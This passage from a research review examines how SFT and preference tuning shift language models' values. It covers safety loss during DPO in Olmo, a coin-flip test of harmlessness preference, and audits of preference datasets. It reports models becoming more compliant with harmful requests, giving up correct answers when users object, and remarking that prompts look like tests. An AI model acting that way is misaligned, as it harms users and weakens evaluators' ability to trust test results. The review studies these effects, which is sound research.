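| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The share of unsafe answers rose during DPO in both pipelines and on both collections. On AILuminate, the Instruct model gave about 49 more unsafe answers than before DPO, too many to attribute to chance. On SORRY-Bench, it gave about ten more, which could be chance.

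In the same figures, SFT had a much larger effect than DPO. On AILuminate, SFT cut the Instruct model's unsafe answers by 30.6 percentage points, and DPO added back 4.1, about an eighth of the drop. The fraction depends on the judge. SORRY-Bench uses its own grading model, which has a lower threshold for counting an answer as compliance. Under that grading, compliance fell from 55.4% to 14.2% during SFT and then rose to 24.9% during DPO, so DPO reversed about a quarter of the drop.

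Latif and colleagues also tested five versions that Ai2 had trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. The share of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for the version trained on instruction-following to 55.7% for the one trained on general prompts. Reinforcement learning without prior SFT can therefore greatly raise or lower a model's rate of unsafe answers.

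Ai2's own safety tests agree only in part. Higher scores are safer here:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

Ettinger and colleagues recorded a clear drop in safety during DPO only in the 32-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model stayed level during DPO and lost two points during reinforcement learning, and the Think model improved at each stage. The loss of safety during DPO is therefore too small to appear on every test, although Sun and colleagues and Latif and colleagues both found it using quite different methods.

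### Predicting the change from the preference data

If DPO causes these changes, it should be possible to predict them from the preference pairs. Sun and colleagues tried to predict the new value ranking from the SFT model and the DPO data, without any training.

Their method uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. For each preference pair $i$, they took the activations for the preferred answer and subtracted those for the rejected one, which gives a difference vector $d_i$. They also built a vector $u_k$ for each value from the sample answers in the test. The predicted shift of value $k$ is the average dot product over all $N$ pairs:

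$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i \cdot u_k$$

A dot product is large when two vectors point in the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average difference between preferred and rejected answers is (2, −1), the vector for playfulness is (1, 0.5) and the vector for privacy is (−0.5, 1). The dot product with the difference is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for playfulness and −1 − 1 = −2 for privacy, so playfulness should rise relative to privacy.

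Only the order of these scores is meaningful, because the value vectors share a large component and almost any dataset might score above zero on a given value. Sun and colleagues compared the predicted order of changes with the actual order after DPO, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.741, so the predicted ranks account for about 55% of the variation in the actual ones. They warn that most of the change was a fall in how often Olmo refuses, and that their method may simply be detecting that fall. One per cent of a dataset gave much the same prediction as the whole, so the signal is spread thinly over many examples.

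Two further experiments come close to proving that the pairs caused the change, which a correlation of this kind cannot do. In one, Sun and colleagues ran DPO on the less safe half of a dataset about helpfulness, and the model became even less safe than when it was trained on the whole dataset. In the other, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a 16,000-pair version of Olmo's own preference data, and the values associated with refusal now rose. Both versions had the same prompts and answers, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference.

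The swapped pairs also changed the model more than the original ones did. Sun and colleagues conclude that making the SFT model safer is easier than undoing the safety it has already learned.

The model's starting point can even reverse the expected effect of preference tuning. Sun and colleagues trained the SFT model on human judgements about harmlessness. The preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, but the model became less safe. Its own usual answers had been safer than both. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports a similar case, in which models remark that a prompt looks like a test. On a shared set of safety prompts, such remarks appear in 21% of the SFT answers and 8% of the preferred answers used for DPO. They are rarer still in the rejected answers, yet DPO made the model produce them less often.

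These results probably arise because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so training can affect other answers even though DPO's loss function compares only the two in a pair. If training makes the style of the preferred answers more probable, some answers the model would otherwise have given must become less probable, including those that were safer than both answers in the pair.

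### A preference for harmless tasks

A different test suggests that DPO can also strengthen a model's preference for avoiding harm. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) gave models an unfinished message from a user who wants one of two tasks done and will toss a coin to decide which. Heads might mean a guide to building a cheap water filter, and tails advice on shopping with a stolen credit card. The message breaks off after "it came up", and the next word should be "heads" or "tails" with equal probability.

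At this point the model is predicting the user's words, so it has no request to accept or refuse. Anthropic's work on the persona selection model introduced the test and reported that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicts either outcome of the coin flip about equally, while the released version predicts that the coin will land on the harmless task. Nguyen wanted to know whether open models do the same, and at which stage of training they start.

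With $p_H$ and $p_T$ as the model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails", the share for heads is

$$q = \frac{p_H}{p_H + p_T}$$

The harmless task's probability is $q$ if heads stands for that task, and $1-q$ otherwise. The bias is the harmless task's probability minus the harmful one's, averaged over 400 prompts. A fair coin gives a bias of zero, and a bias of 0.40 means that the model gives the harmless task an average probability of 70%. The prompts pair each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones, and each pair appears in four versions that swap the order of the tasks and the sides of the coin. A preference for the word "heads" or for the task listed first therefore doesn't affect the bias.

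| Instruction-tuned model | Bias | Probability of the harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.078 | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.235 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.662 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.584 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.257 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.577 | 79% |

The base models showed near-zero bias at every size, apart from a mild bias in the largest Qwen. Nguyen reports that the bias grows with size in all three families, except that Gemma 3 4B leaned slightly towards the harmful task. The growth is uneven, though, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored higher than the 32-billion-parameter one in these figures. Llama models showed less bias than Qwen models of similar size.

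A prediction about a coin is very different from a value, so Nguyen also asked six of the models directly which task they would prefer to do. They chose the harmless one every time, though with varying confidence. Task pairs that produced a more confident choice also tended to produce a stronger coin bias, with a correlation of 0.46 across all the models. The coin test therefore seems to reflect something about the assistant's own preferences, if only roughly.

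### When the preference appears

Nguyen tested the checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct to find which training stage was responsible for the bias. The bias was about 0.10 in the base model, barely moved during SFT, and jumped to about 0.40 during DPO. After reinforcement learning, it stayed at that level when the prompt was plain text but rose further when the prompt used the model's chat format. In Olmo 3 32B Think, which also went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, the bias stayed close to the base model's level throughout.

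Nguyen attributes the difference to the preference data. The Instruct pairs compare chat answers, so the model learns from them how an assistant should behave, while the Think pairs contrast strong and weak reasoning. On this account, the effect of DPO depends on what distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

The explanation is plausible but too simple. By Ettinger and colleagues' count, only about a third of the 200,000 Think prompts come from mathematics, coding and science collections. Many of the others are ordinary chat requests, and nearly 12,000 are safety prompts, so the Think pairs cover assistant behaviour too. They differ from the Instruct pairs in that every answer includes a long chain of reasoning, and the Instruct data contain additional pairs chosen by GPT-4.1. The two models also went through different SFT. Any of these differences could explain why the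 bias appears in only one pipeline.

Nguyen also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to the activations at earlier layers. The base model had a hidden bias that reached 0.31 about nine-tenths of the way through the network, before the last layers cancelled most of it. SFT removed most of this bias. DPO then created a stronger one that peaked at about 0.60, and the last layers no longer cancelled it. The bias in a model's output can therefore stay flat between the base model and the SFT model even when the model has changed internally. The result also gives some support to the pretraining view, since the base model already had a weak form of the preference.

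Other kinds of training besides DPO can also change this bias. Nguyen tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the sports and finance data cut the bias from 0.62 to about 0.11. In Llama 3.1 8B, they reversed it, to −0.14 and −0.17. The training data contained only ordinary user requests, so it gave no reason to predict different users. The change in the assistant's behavior apparently spread to the model's predictions about the user.

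Nguyen points to two other studies of 32-billion-parameter Olmo models in which a trait first appeared or spread during DPO. One was about a model's ability to report on its own internal states, and the other was about its ability to recognise text it had written. These results make it less likely that the jump in the coin-flip test is a quirk of that test, although neither ability is a value.

### How DPO can do both

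Sun and colleagues found that DPO lowers the priority of safety, while Nguyen found that it creates a preference for harmless tasks. Model size is one possible reason for the difference. Sun and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters, and Nguyen tested one with 32 billion. The preference Nguyen found is generally weaker in small models, so a small Olmo model might not show it at all.

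However, size can't be the whole explanation, because Ai2's safety score for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct fell from 92.1 to 88.9 during DPO. Nguyen saw the preference for harmless tasks appear in the same model at the same stage. Differences in data are not a good explanation either, since both Instruct models were trained on versions of the same collection of preference pairs.

More importantly, a safety test gives the model one harmful request to help with or decline, while the coin-flip test pits a harmful task against a harmless one. A model can become more willing to do both tasks and still prefer the harmless one more strongly than before. Suppose DPO raises the chance of helping with a harmful request from 3% to 5%, and with a harmless one from 80% to 99%. The model is now less safe, but the gap between the two tasks has grown from 77 to 94 percentage points.

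This would fit preference data that reward helpfulness in general. The preferred answers mostly come from stronger models that engage fully with the request, so DPO could make Olmo more likely to help and less likely to refuse. This is only an inference, because Sun and colleagues did not use the coin-flip test and Nguyen did not rank values. Running both tests on both sizes of Olmo would show whether the two effects occur together.

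### Repeated answers and social roles

DPO also makes Olmo's answers less varied. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 4,442 open requests for an arbitrary choice, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. The paper calls a model biased (meaning repetitive, not prejudiced) on a request if the model gives the same answer more than 65% of the time. After SFT, Olmo 3 7B answered "Monarch" to the butterfly request every time.

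The researchers then placed each choice in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called the bias deep if the favourite answer usually stayed the same, and shallow if it didn't.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Requests with a bias | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 17.8% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After SFT | 35.8% | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After DPO | 46.2% | not given | not given |
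| Final | 51.5% | 12.6% | 38.9% |

SFT increased bias by 18 percentage points, DPO by about 10 and reinforcement learning by about 5. Almost all of the increase was in shallow biases, which disappear when the question changes. Deep biases stayed near the base model's level. The SFT model's favourite answer matched the base model's more often as biases got deeper, from 21% of the time for the shallowest to 62% for the deepest.

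Choosing a butterfly involves no values, but the result suggests that value tests should be read with caution. If DPO makes a model repeat itself, a slight lean on a contested question could become a firm stance that appears under one wording but doesn't hold under others. Reinforcement learning also increased repetition but left Sun and colleagues' value ranking almost unchanged, so a model can become more predictable without changing its priorities.

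The previous generation of Olmo offers weaker evidence that preference tuning changes values. *RoleConflictBench* (Shin, Song et al., 2025) contains 13,914 short stories in which two social roles make competing demands. For example, a researcher with a paper due might get a call about a sick child. The model picks which role should come first, and the urgency of each demand varies from story to story. A score of 0 means the model always picks the role with the more urgent demand, 50 is what random choices would give, and 125 means the model follows a fixed ranking of roles regardless of urgency.

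| Model | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 85.6 | 78.4 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 75.2 | 79.5 | 82.8 |

In OLMo 2, SFT lowered the score by seven points, and later training changed it by less than one point. Post-training also changed the model's priorities, reducing family roles' share of its total preference from 56.9% to 42.9% and increasing the shares of the other roles. In Qwen 3, SFT moved the score by 4.3 points and later training moved it by 3.3. The OLMo 2 scores fit the view that SFT matters most, while the Qwen 3 scores suggest a larger role for the later stages. Neither pair of scores isolates the effect of preference tuning, because the final models may also have gone through other reinforcement learning.

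### Who wrote the preferred answers

Hardly any human judgement went into Olmo's preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, by Camila Blank and others, gives the breakdown for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model. About half the data, 125,000 pairs, matches an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a very small Qwen model. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from those written by 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations.

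One could therefore object that Olmo's DPO stage really copies other models. If Qwen expresses some safety values less strongly than Olmo's SFT model did, training on Qwen's answers would weaken those values in Olmo, whatever people might have preferred. The objection may also apply to the coin-flip result, since Qwen models had some of the strongest biases in Nguyen's test. But the Think pairs came from the same two Qwen models and did not produce that bias, so copying from Qwen cannot explain the bias on its own.

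Blank and colleagues tested the idea directly for sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study could answer, then pushed back in 11 ways. Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. After training on the Qwen pairs alone, the rate was 35%. Reversing those pairs, so that the small model's answers were preferred, lowered the rate to 0.6%.

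The large Qwen model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, so the student learned a difference between its two teachers. Blank and colleagues repeated the training with 15 pairs of teachers from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. The more sycophantic the preferred teacher was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic the student became. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in sycophancy between students.

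This result supports both the objection and the case that preference tuning changes values. The sycophancy came from other models, but it entered Olmo through the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. When Blank and colleagues used the same preferred answers for further SFT, sycophancy rose less than half as much as with DPO. The experiment shows that preference tuning can change how a model weighs accuracy against pleasing the user, but not that human preferences would have the same effect.

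### Evidence from other families

Nearly all the evidence that tracks a released model across training stages comes from Olmo because, as Liu, Bhatia and colleagues note, many other open models have no public SFT checkpoint. Without one, nobody outside the company can separate the effects of SFT from those of later training. Olmo may not be typical, because few developers are known to build half of their preference pairs from one response by a large model and one by a very small model. When Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on two older preference datasets, they concluded that values had hardly changed, although some of their figures show larger changes.

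Researchers have also used preference tuning to change values on purpose. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (2026) describes models trained on subsets of existing preference datasets, each selected to promote one of 15 values. The training often strengthened related values as well, and sometimes contrasting ones. Promoting positive values made the models safer, but promoting any of the 15 values also made them more validating and sycophantic. Preference data selected to promote a value can evidently change a model's values, but an ordinary mixture may have a much smaller effect, or one in another direction.

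An experiment with the Llama-based Tülu 3 comes closest to repeating the Olmo result in another model family. Tülu 3's official DPO stage, which used pairs chosen by a GPT model, slightly lowered the rate of sycophantic agreement. Blank and colleagues then ran DPO on the Tülu SFT model with the same prompts, but took the preferred answers from the large Qwen model and the rejected ones from the small one. This more than doubled the rate.

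## Do preference datasets contrast values?

Preference tuning can teach a model a value only if the preferred and rejected answers differ in it, because what they share drops out of the training signal. Researchers who credit SFT with shaping a model's values argue that ordinary preference pairs differ too little in values to undo what SFT taught. If they are right, the small value changes in some experiments are due to the data, and other data could produce larger ones. Otherwise, preference tuning itself may be bad at changing values.

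The value gap is the difference in values between the preferred and the rejected answer in a pair. Bhatia and colleagues calculate it as the distance between the two answers' sets of stance probabilities, which they estimate with GPT-4o as in their test of models:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{s}\big(p_w(s)-p_l(s)\big)^2}$$

Here $p_w(s)$ is the probability that the preferred answer takes stance $s$, and $p_l(s)$ is the same for the rejected answer. The distance is zero when the two sets match and about 1.41 when the answers certainly take different stances. Two invented pairs, both about whether a country should admit more immigrants, show the contrast:

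| Pair | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs in style | Lists the arguments for and against under headings | Gives the same arguments in one untidy paragraph | 0.05 |
| Differs in stance | Argues for more immigration because employers need workers | Argues for less because housing is short | 1.24 |

For the first pair, the probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition are 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 for the preferred answer, and 0.08, 0.86 and 0.06 for the rejected one. For the second pair, they are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for the preferred answer, and 0.03, 0.07 and 0.90 for the rejected one. Training on thousands of pairs like the first would teach a model to use headings, while training on thousands like the second would teach it to support immigration.

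### Audits of UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF

Bhatia and colleagues estimated the gap in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the two datasets on which they had found little change in values. Most of the gaps in both datasets are small, and many are close to zero. So when the preferred answer on a contested topic is neutral, the rejected one usually is too. They say most pairs differ instead in length, tone or writing style.

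This audit supports their explanation, but it has two limitations. It measures how far apart two answers' stances are but not in which direction, so it cannot show whether the judges tended to prefer one stance when the answers differed. GPT-4o was also instructed to count an answer as neutral if it avoids taking a stance, so a flat refusal and a detailed account of both sides can have a gap of almost zero, even though only the second engages with the question.

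Bhatia and colleagues cite three earlier audits that, by their account, also found limited contrast in values. In one of them, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, sorted conversations into seven groups of values. Five annotators labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF by hand, and the researchers trained a classifier on these labels. They then applied it to all 338,704 preferred and rejected conversations in the dataset. The totals for the two sides are almost identical:

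| Value | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

The largest difference in the table, 0.13 percentage points, amounts to about 220 conversations out of 169,000. But the method makes a close match likely whatever the answers contain. The classifier reads at most 128 tokens of each text, which includes the user's words, and these are the same on both sides of a pair. The labels also depend heavily on what the user asks. In an example from Obi and colleagues, a user wants to buy a slave and the assistant replies "Are you sure you want to do that?" They class this exchange under justice and rights, and a worse reply to the same request might well receive the same label.

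Matching totals could also hide differences within pairs. If judges preferred justice to knowledge in half the pairs and knowledge to justice in the other half, the totals would still match. The audit is better evidence of which subjects HH-RLHF covers than of what its judges preferred. Most of the conversations are requests for information, and few concern rights or justice.

Another of the three, a 2025 paper by Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and others, introduced a preference dataset called Community Alignment. Bhatia and colleagues also cite it for the concern that answers written by language models fail to capture the diversity of human values. This would limit any preference dataset built from such answers, because judges cannot choose a position that neither answer takes.

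### What the preferences track

The third audit, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), starts from the answers instead of a list of values. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a numerical representation of a text into a small number of active features, which people can often describe in words, such as "uses headers". The method then looks for features that predict which answer the judges preferred. It separates what a dataset can measure, which depends on how the answers differ, from what the judges favoured.

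A small number of features explains most of the preferences across seven datasets. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports five to ten such features for each of six widely used datasets. It gives the example of a preference for multi-paragraph answers with headers. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' view that style dominates.

Some of the features do involve values. Movva and colleagues report that users of LMArena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance. Training on the original votes had evidently made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, even though most votes concerned other things.

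### DPO on one value at a time

If ordinary pairs contain little contrast, selecting pairs that do contrast a value should make preference tuning more effective. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues tested this in October 2026 (Bhatia worked on both studies). They gathered 334,610 pairs from six public datasets and had Qwen 3.6 27B compare the two answers in each pair on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. For each value, the model gave the probabilities that the first answer followed it better, that the second did, and that neither did. A pair counted as relevant to a value if the probabilities for the two answers differed by at least 0.5.

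| Dataset | Pairs compared | Pairs that differ on at least one value |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 126,688 | 82.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 66.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,135 | 92.9% |
| HH-RLHF | 42,537 | 86.5% |
| WildFeedback | 20,181 | 94.1% |
| HelpSteer 2 | 10,162 | 90.1% |

These figures come from a study that defines values differently from the audit that found almost no value gap in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, so the two results need not conflict. The 66 values include avoiding padding, giving clear answers without hedging, and not asking needless questions. Two neutral answers about abortion can differ on all of these. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety training, has the lowest share in the table, so a high share does not mean that a dataset is mostly about moral questions.

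A pair also counts if its responses differ on any one of the 66 values. If the values were independent and a pair had only a 4% chance of differing on each, about 93% of pairs would differ on at least one. The real values overlap, so the typical chance per value is probably higher, but a high total is still compatible with little contrast on any particular value. The researchers left out 17 of the 66 values because public data did not contain enough suitable pairs for them.

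For each of the remaining 49 values, they assembled 4,000 pairs and used no pair for more than one value. The four base models were Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 8 and 30 billion. They trained these models with SFT on the value-filtered Tülu 3 examples, then ran DPO separately for each value. For comparison, they trained the base models on single values with SFT, using synthetic example answers.

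The test used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. A judge scored how well the model followed each value, and the researchers averaged these scores to get a number $a$ between 0 and 1. If training changes the score from $a$ to $a'$, the effect is

$$E = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 is an effect of 0.25, because the gain is a quarter of the 0.40 needed to reach perfect adherence. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 is an effect of −0.25, but here the change is divided by the original score.

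Across the eight combinations of model and method, training on a value closed an average of 26% to 42% of the remaining distance. For Qwen 3 8B with DPO, the average was 33%, a rise of 0.17 in the score. Every model had room to move much further, but these are clear changes from only 4,000 pairs.

The same Qwen 3 8B runs also changed values they did not target. The average absolute effect on these values was 0.18, more than half the effect on the target value. In the most extreme case, training on one value reduced adherence to another by 79%. Two answers paired because one is more candid may also differ in warmth, caution or length, and DPO trains the model on all of these differences. The similarity between two values' descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly training on one affected the other. Comparing the model's internal activations when it applied each value raised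 the correlation to 0.45.

The model family made surprisingly little difference to the pattern of side effects:

| Patterns compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Small and large model of one family, both with DPO | 0.93 |
| Olmo and Qwen, both with DPO | 0.89 to 0.92 |
| DPO and SFT on the same base model | 0.60 to 0.69 |

With the same preference pairs, Olmo and Qwen responded similarly despite their different pretraining. Some values may be easy to strengthen whatever the training data, which would raise all these correlations. The lower correlations between DPO and SFT can't be attributed to the algorithm alone, because the SFT runs also used different data and started directly from the base models. The correlations compare only how the effects rank, not their size, so one family could still move further than another.

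One weakness of the study is that Qwen 3.6 27B both chose the training pairs and judged the results. A model trained on what Qwen considers candid will do well when Qwen scores it for candour. The researchers also selected pairs by how strongly the two answers contrasted, regardless of which one the original judges had preferred. The experiment shows that public datasets contain enough material to teach many values, but not that the original preferences would teach them.

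### When a value and a style go together

A large value gap does not guarantee that a model will learn the value. The preferred answers may share a style as well, and then the data cannot show which of the two the judges cared about. Suppose that a reward is the sum of a weight $a$ for following a value and a weight $b$ for using formal language. If every preferred answer has both features and every rejected answer has neither, the probability of the observed choice is

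$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma(a+b)$$

Weights of 0.6 for the value and 1.4 for formality predict the observed choice with a probability of 88%, and so do weights of 1.4 for the value and 0.6 for formality. Their predictions differ only when a new choice separates the features. If an informal answer follows the value and a formal one does not, the probability of choosing the informal answer is $\sigma(a-b)$, where $a$ is the weight for the value and $b$ is the weight for formality. That is 31% with the first set of weights and 69% with the second.

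*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is a test built on this principle. In one case, a user always chooses an AI tool that avoids harm and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and behaves the same for everyone. The final choice swaps the surface features, so the harm-avoiding tool behaves the same for everyone and the error-correcting tool adapts to its users. The model must predict which one the user will choose. The benchmark uses 11 values, such as justice, fidelity and tradition, and 20 surface preferences that human raters considered shallow.

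Nine models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families followed the value in only 30% of 104,725 trials and the surface feature in the rest. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest rate of following the value, at 40%, and GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest, at 23%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 followed the value more often than the 70-billion-parameter version, at 37% compared with 24%. More examples did not help: the rate was 31% with the fewest and 30% with 40. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

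Ashkinaze and colleagues put all the example choices in the prompt and did not train any model on them. The results therefore show how finished models interpret a list of someone's choices. They do not show what a model would learn from the same choices through DPO or RLHF, and the researchers leave fine-tuning to future work. The researchers suggest that the test may reveal tendencies that the models acquired from their large training datasets, but it cannot show whether those tendencies came from preference tuning.

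The surface feature is also a valid answer in this test, because both features predict the user's earlier choices perfectly and someone might care more about whether a tool adapts. In a check of the materials, people predicted the choice that matched the value in 91% of cases, but the researchers had told them which value the user held. The check therefore does not show how often people would infer the value from the examples alone.

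The benchmark still identifies a problem for preference data. If judges prefer honest answers that are also longer, a model could learn to write longer answers without becoming more honest. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that DPO can at least partly avoid this problem, because their models chose different actions in new scenarios. However, they did not separate each value from the styles that accompanied it, so their experiment does not show how much of what the models learned was the value rather than the style.

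### The method or the data

The evidence suggests that tuning on standard datasets has weak effects mainly because of the data. When Bhatia and colleagues trained on artificial pairs with opposing stances, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53, compared with 0.02 on UltraFeedback, although PPO and SimPO responded much less to the artificial pairs. The 49-value study supports the same conclusion, since it found clear effects with real preference pairs. Stronger training settings cannot explain those effects, because the study used the same beta as Bhatia and colleagues' DPO runs, half the learning rate, and about 250 training steps per value instead of about 5,700. The two studies used different tests, however, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable.

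However, the average value gap is a poor predictor of how far a dataset will move a model. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, the two answers might take opposite sides on immigration every time, with judges preferring each side 500 times. The average gap would be large, but the preferences would favour neither side overall. In another dataset of 1,000 pairs, the answers might differ in compliance in only 50, where one answer helps and the other refuses, with judges preferring the helpful answer 45 times. The average gap would be small, but the judges would have chosen compliance in 90% of the pairs where the answers differed on it.

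In the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% preference corresponds to a reward advantage of about 2.2. In the earlier worked example, an advantage of 0.1 doubled the share of supportive answers. The 950 other pairs do not push the model back towards refusing, because they contain no contrast on that point. But they take up most of the training steps, so a short run would not reach the full effect.

This could explain why preference tuning seems to change values in one study but not in another. Judges who dislike refusals can make a model more compliant without giving it a view on abortion. This may be why Olmo gives safety lower priority after DPO. In Murthy and colleagues' experiments, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF shifted models in different directions, which also suggests that the two datasets encode different preferences, although those runs included SFT on the preferred answers.

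A better audit would report the direction of differences separately for each value, as Sun and colleagues' activation method does. Combining Liu, Bhatia and colleagues' labels with the original judges' choices could support a similar audit of all six of their datasets. This audit would show which values a dataset consistently rewards, even when most of its pairs differ only in style.

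## Do the algorithm and the order of stages matter?

The same preference data can change a model's stances a lot or hardly at all, depending on the algorithm and on what the model learned earlier. SFT and DPO usually change stances more than PPO and GRPO, probably because SFT and DPO can train a model on answers it would rarely write itself. The evidence comes mainly from two controlled experiments. Bhatia and colleagues kept the preference pairs fixed and varied the algorithm. Liu, Xu and colleagues varied the algorithm, the order of the stages and the mix of opinions in the data.

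### Three algorithms on the same opposing answers

Bhatia and colleagues built a preference dataset with a large value gap. They took prompts related to their 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. For each prompt, Qwen 2.5 72B wrote one answer that supported the topic and one that opposed it, which gave 9,453 pairs. They trained models with the supporting answers labeled as preferred, then repeated the training with the labels reversed. Both versions contain the same text, so any difference between their effects comes from the labels.

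The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had gone through SFT on WildChat:

| Algorithm | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Mean of 11 topics, support preferred | Mean of 11 topics, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.42 | +0.49 |
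| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.17 | +0.01 |

The paper's main text gives 0.46 as the change in support, but the appendix shows that opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO moved the model only partway and that opposition did not become its dominant stance. But opposing answers must have ended at about half of all answers, or more. Their share started at about 0.03 or higher, since a SimPO run from the same starting model lowered it by that amount. On abortion, DPO raised the share of opposing answers by 0.90, so at most a tenth of answers could have taken any other stance.

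Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the SFT model already leans towards, but only partly establishes a stance it does not lean towards. The Llama averages do not show this, because opposition rose slightly more than support. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fits the claim much better. Its support rose by an average of 0.44 when the labels favoured support, while its opposition rose by only 0.23 when they favoured opposition. On immigration, support rose by 0.56 and opposition by 0.16. How easily DPO can reverse a stance therefore seems to depend on the model family.

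Their explanation for the difference is that DPO's training signal is strongest when the reference model already considers the preferred answer likely. The loss function does not work this way. Write $\Delta$ for the amount by which training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The strength of the push on a pair is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

At the start of training, $\Delta$ is zero for every pair, so the push is $\beta/2$ however likely the preferred answer is under the reference model. A better explanation, suggested by the earlier worked example, is that with the same reward advantage, a stance that starts with a lower probability also ends with a lower one.

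### Why PPO and SimPO changed less

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty and report that a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. But PPO had a large effect when training started from a model fine-tuned on Alpaca instead of WildChat. When the preference data favored opposition to immigration, PPO raised opposition by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. The averages across the 11 topics were 0.36 and 0.27. The paper reports identical changes for Llama and Qwen in this experiment, although the drift times differ, so at least one of the two tables must contain an error. Whichever model the figures belong to, they show that PPO does not always preserve the values set by SFT.

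The contrast may arise because PPO learns from answers that the model writes during training. A model trained on WildChat mostly writes neutral answers. The reward model was trained only on supporting and opposing answers, so it had little basis for preferring one neutral answer to another. A model trained on Alpaca takes sides more often, which gives PPO more opinionated answers to reward or penalise.

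*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) found a similar limit on a different task. It compared nine ways of training the same model to answer from a supplied text, even when the text contradicts what the model learned earlier. GRPO brought small gains, SFT moderate ones and DPO the largest. The paper restricts its conclusion about GRPO to models that rarely produce the desired answer when sampled.

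Bhatia and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times as high for DPO as for SimPO or PPO, so part of DPO's advantage over SimPO may come from larger training steps. The learning rate cannot explain every difference between the two, though, because SimPO changed some stances more than DPO did on UltraFeedback.

Bhatia and colleagues instead point to SimPO's fixed margin. Let $m$ be the average log probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. SimPO's loss is

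$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma(\beta m-\gamma)$$

where $\gamma$ is the target margin. They argue that training has little further effect once $\beta m$ reaches $\gamma$. But the strength of the push is $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta m)$, which is still half its maximum at that point. With their $\gamma$ of 0.5, $\beta m$ would have to reach about 3.4 before the push fell to 5% of its maximum.

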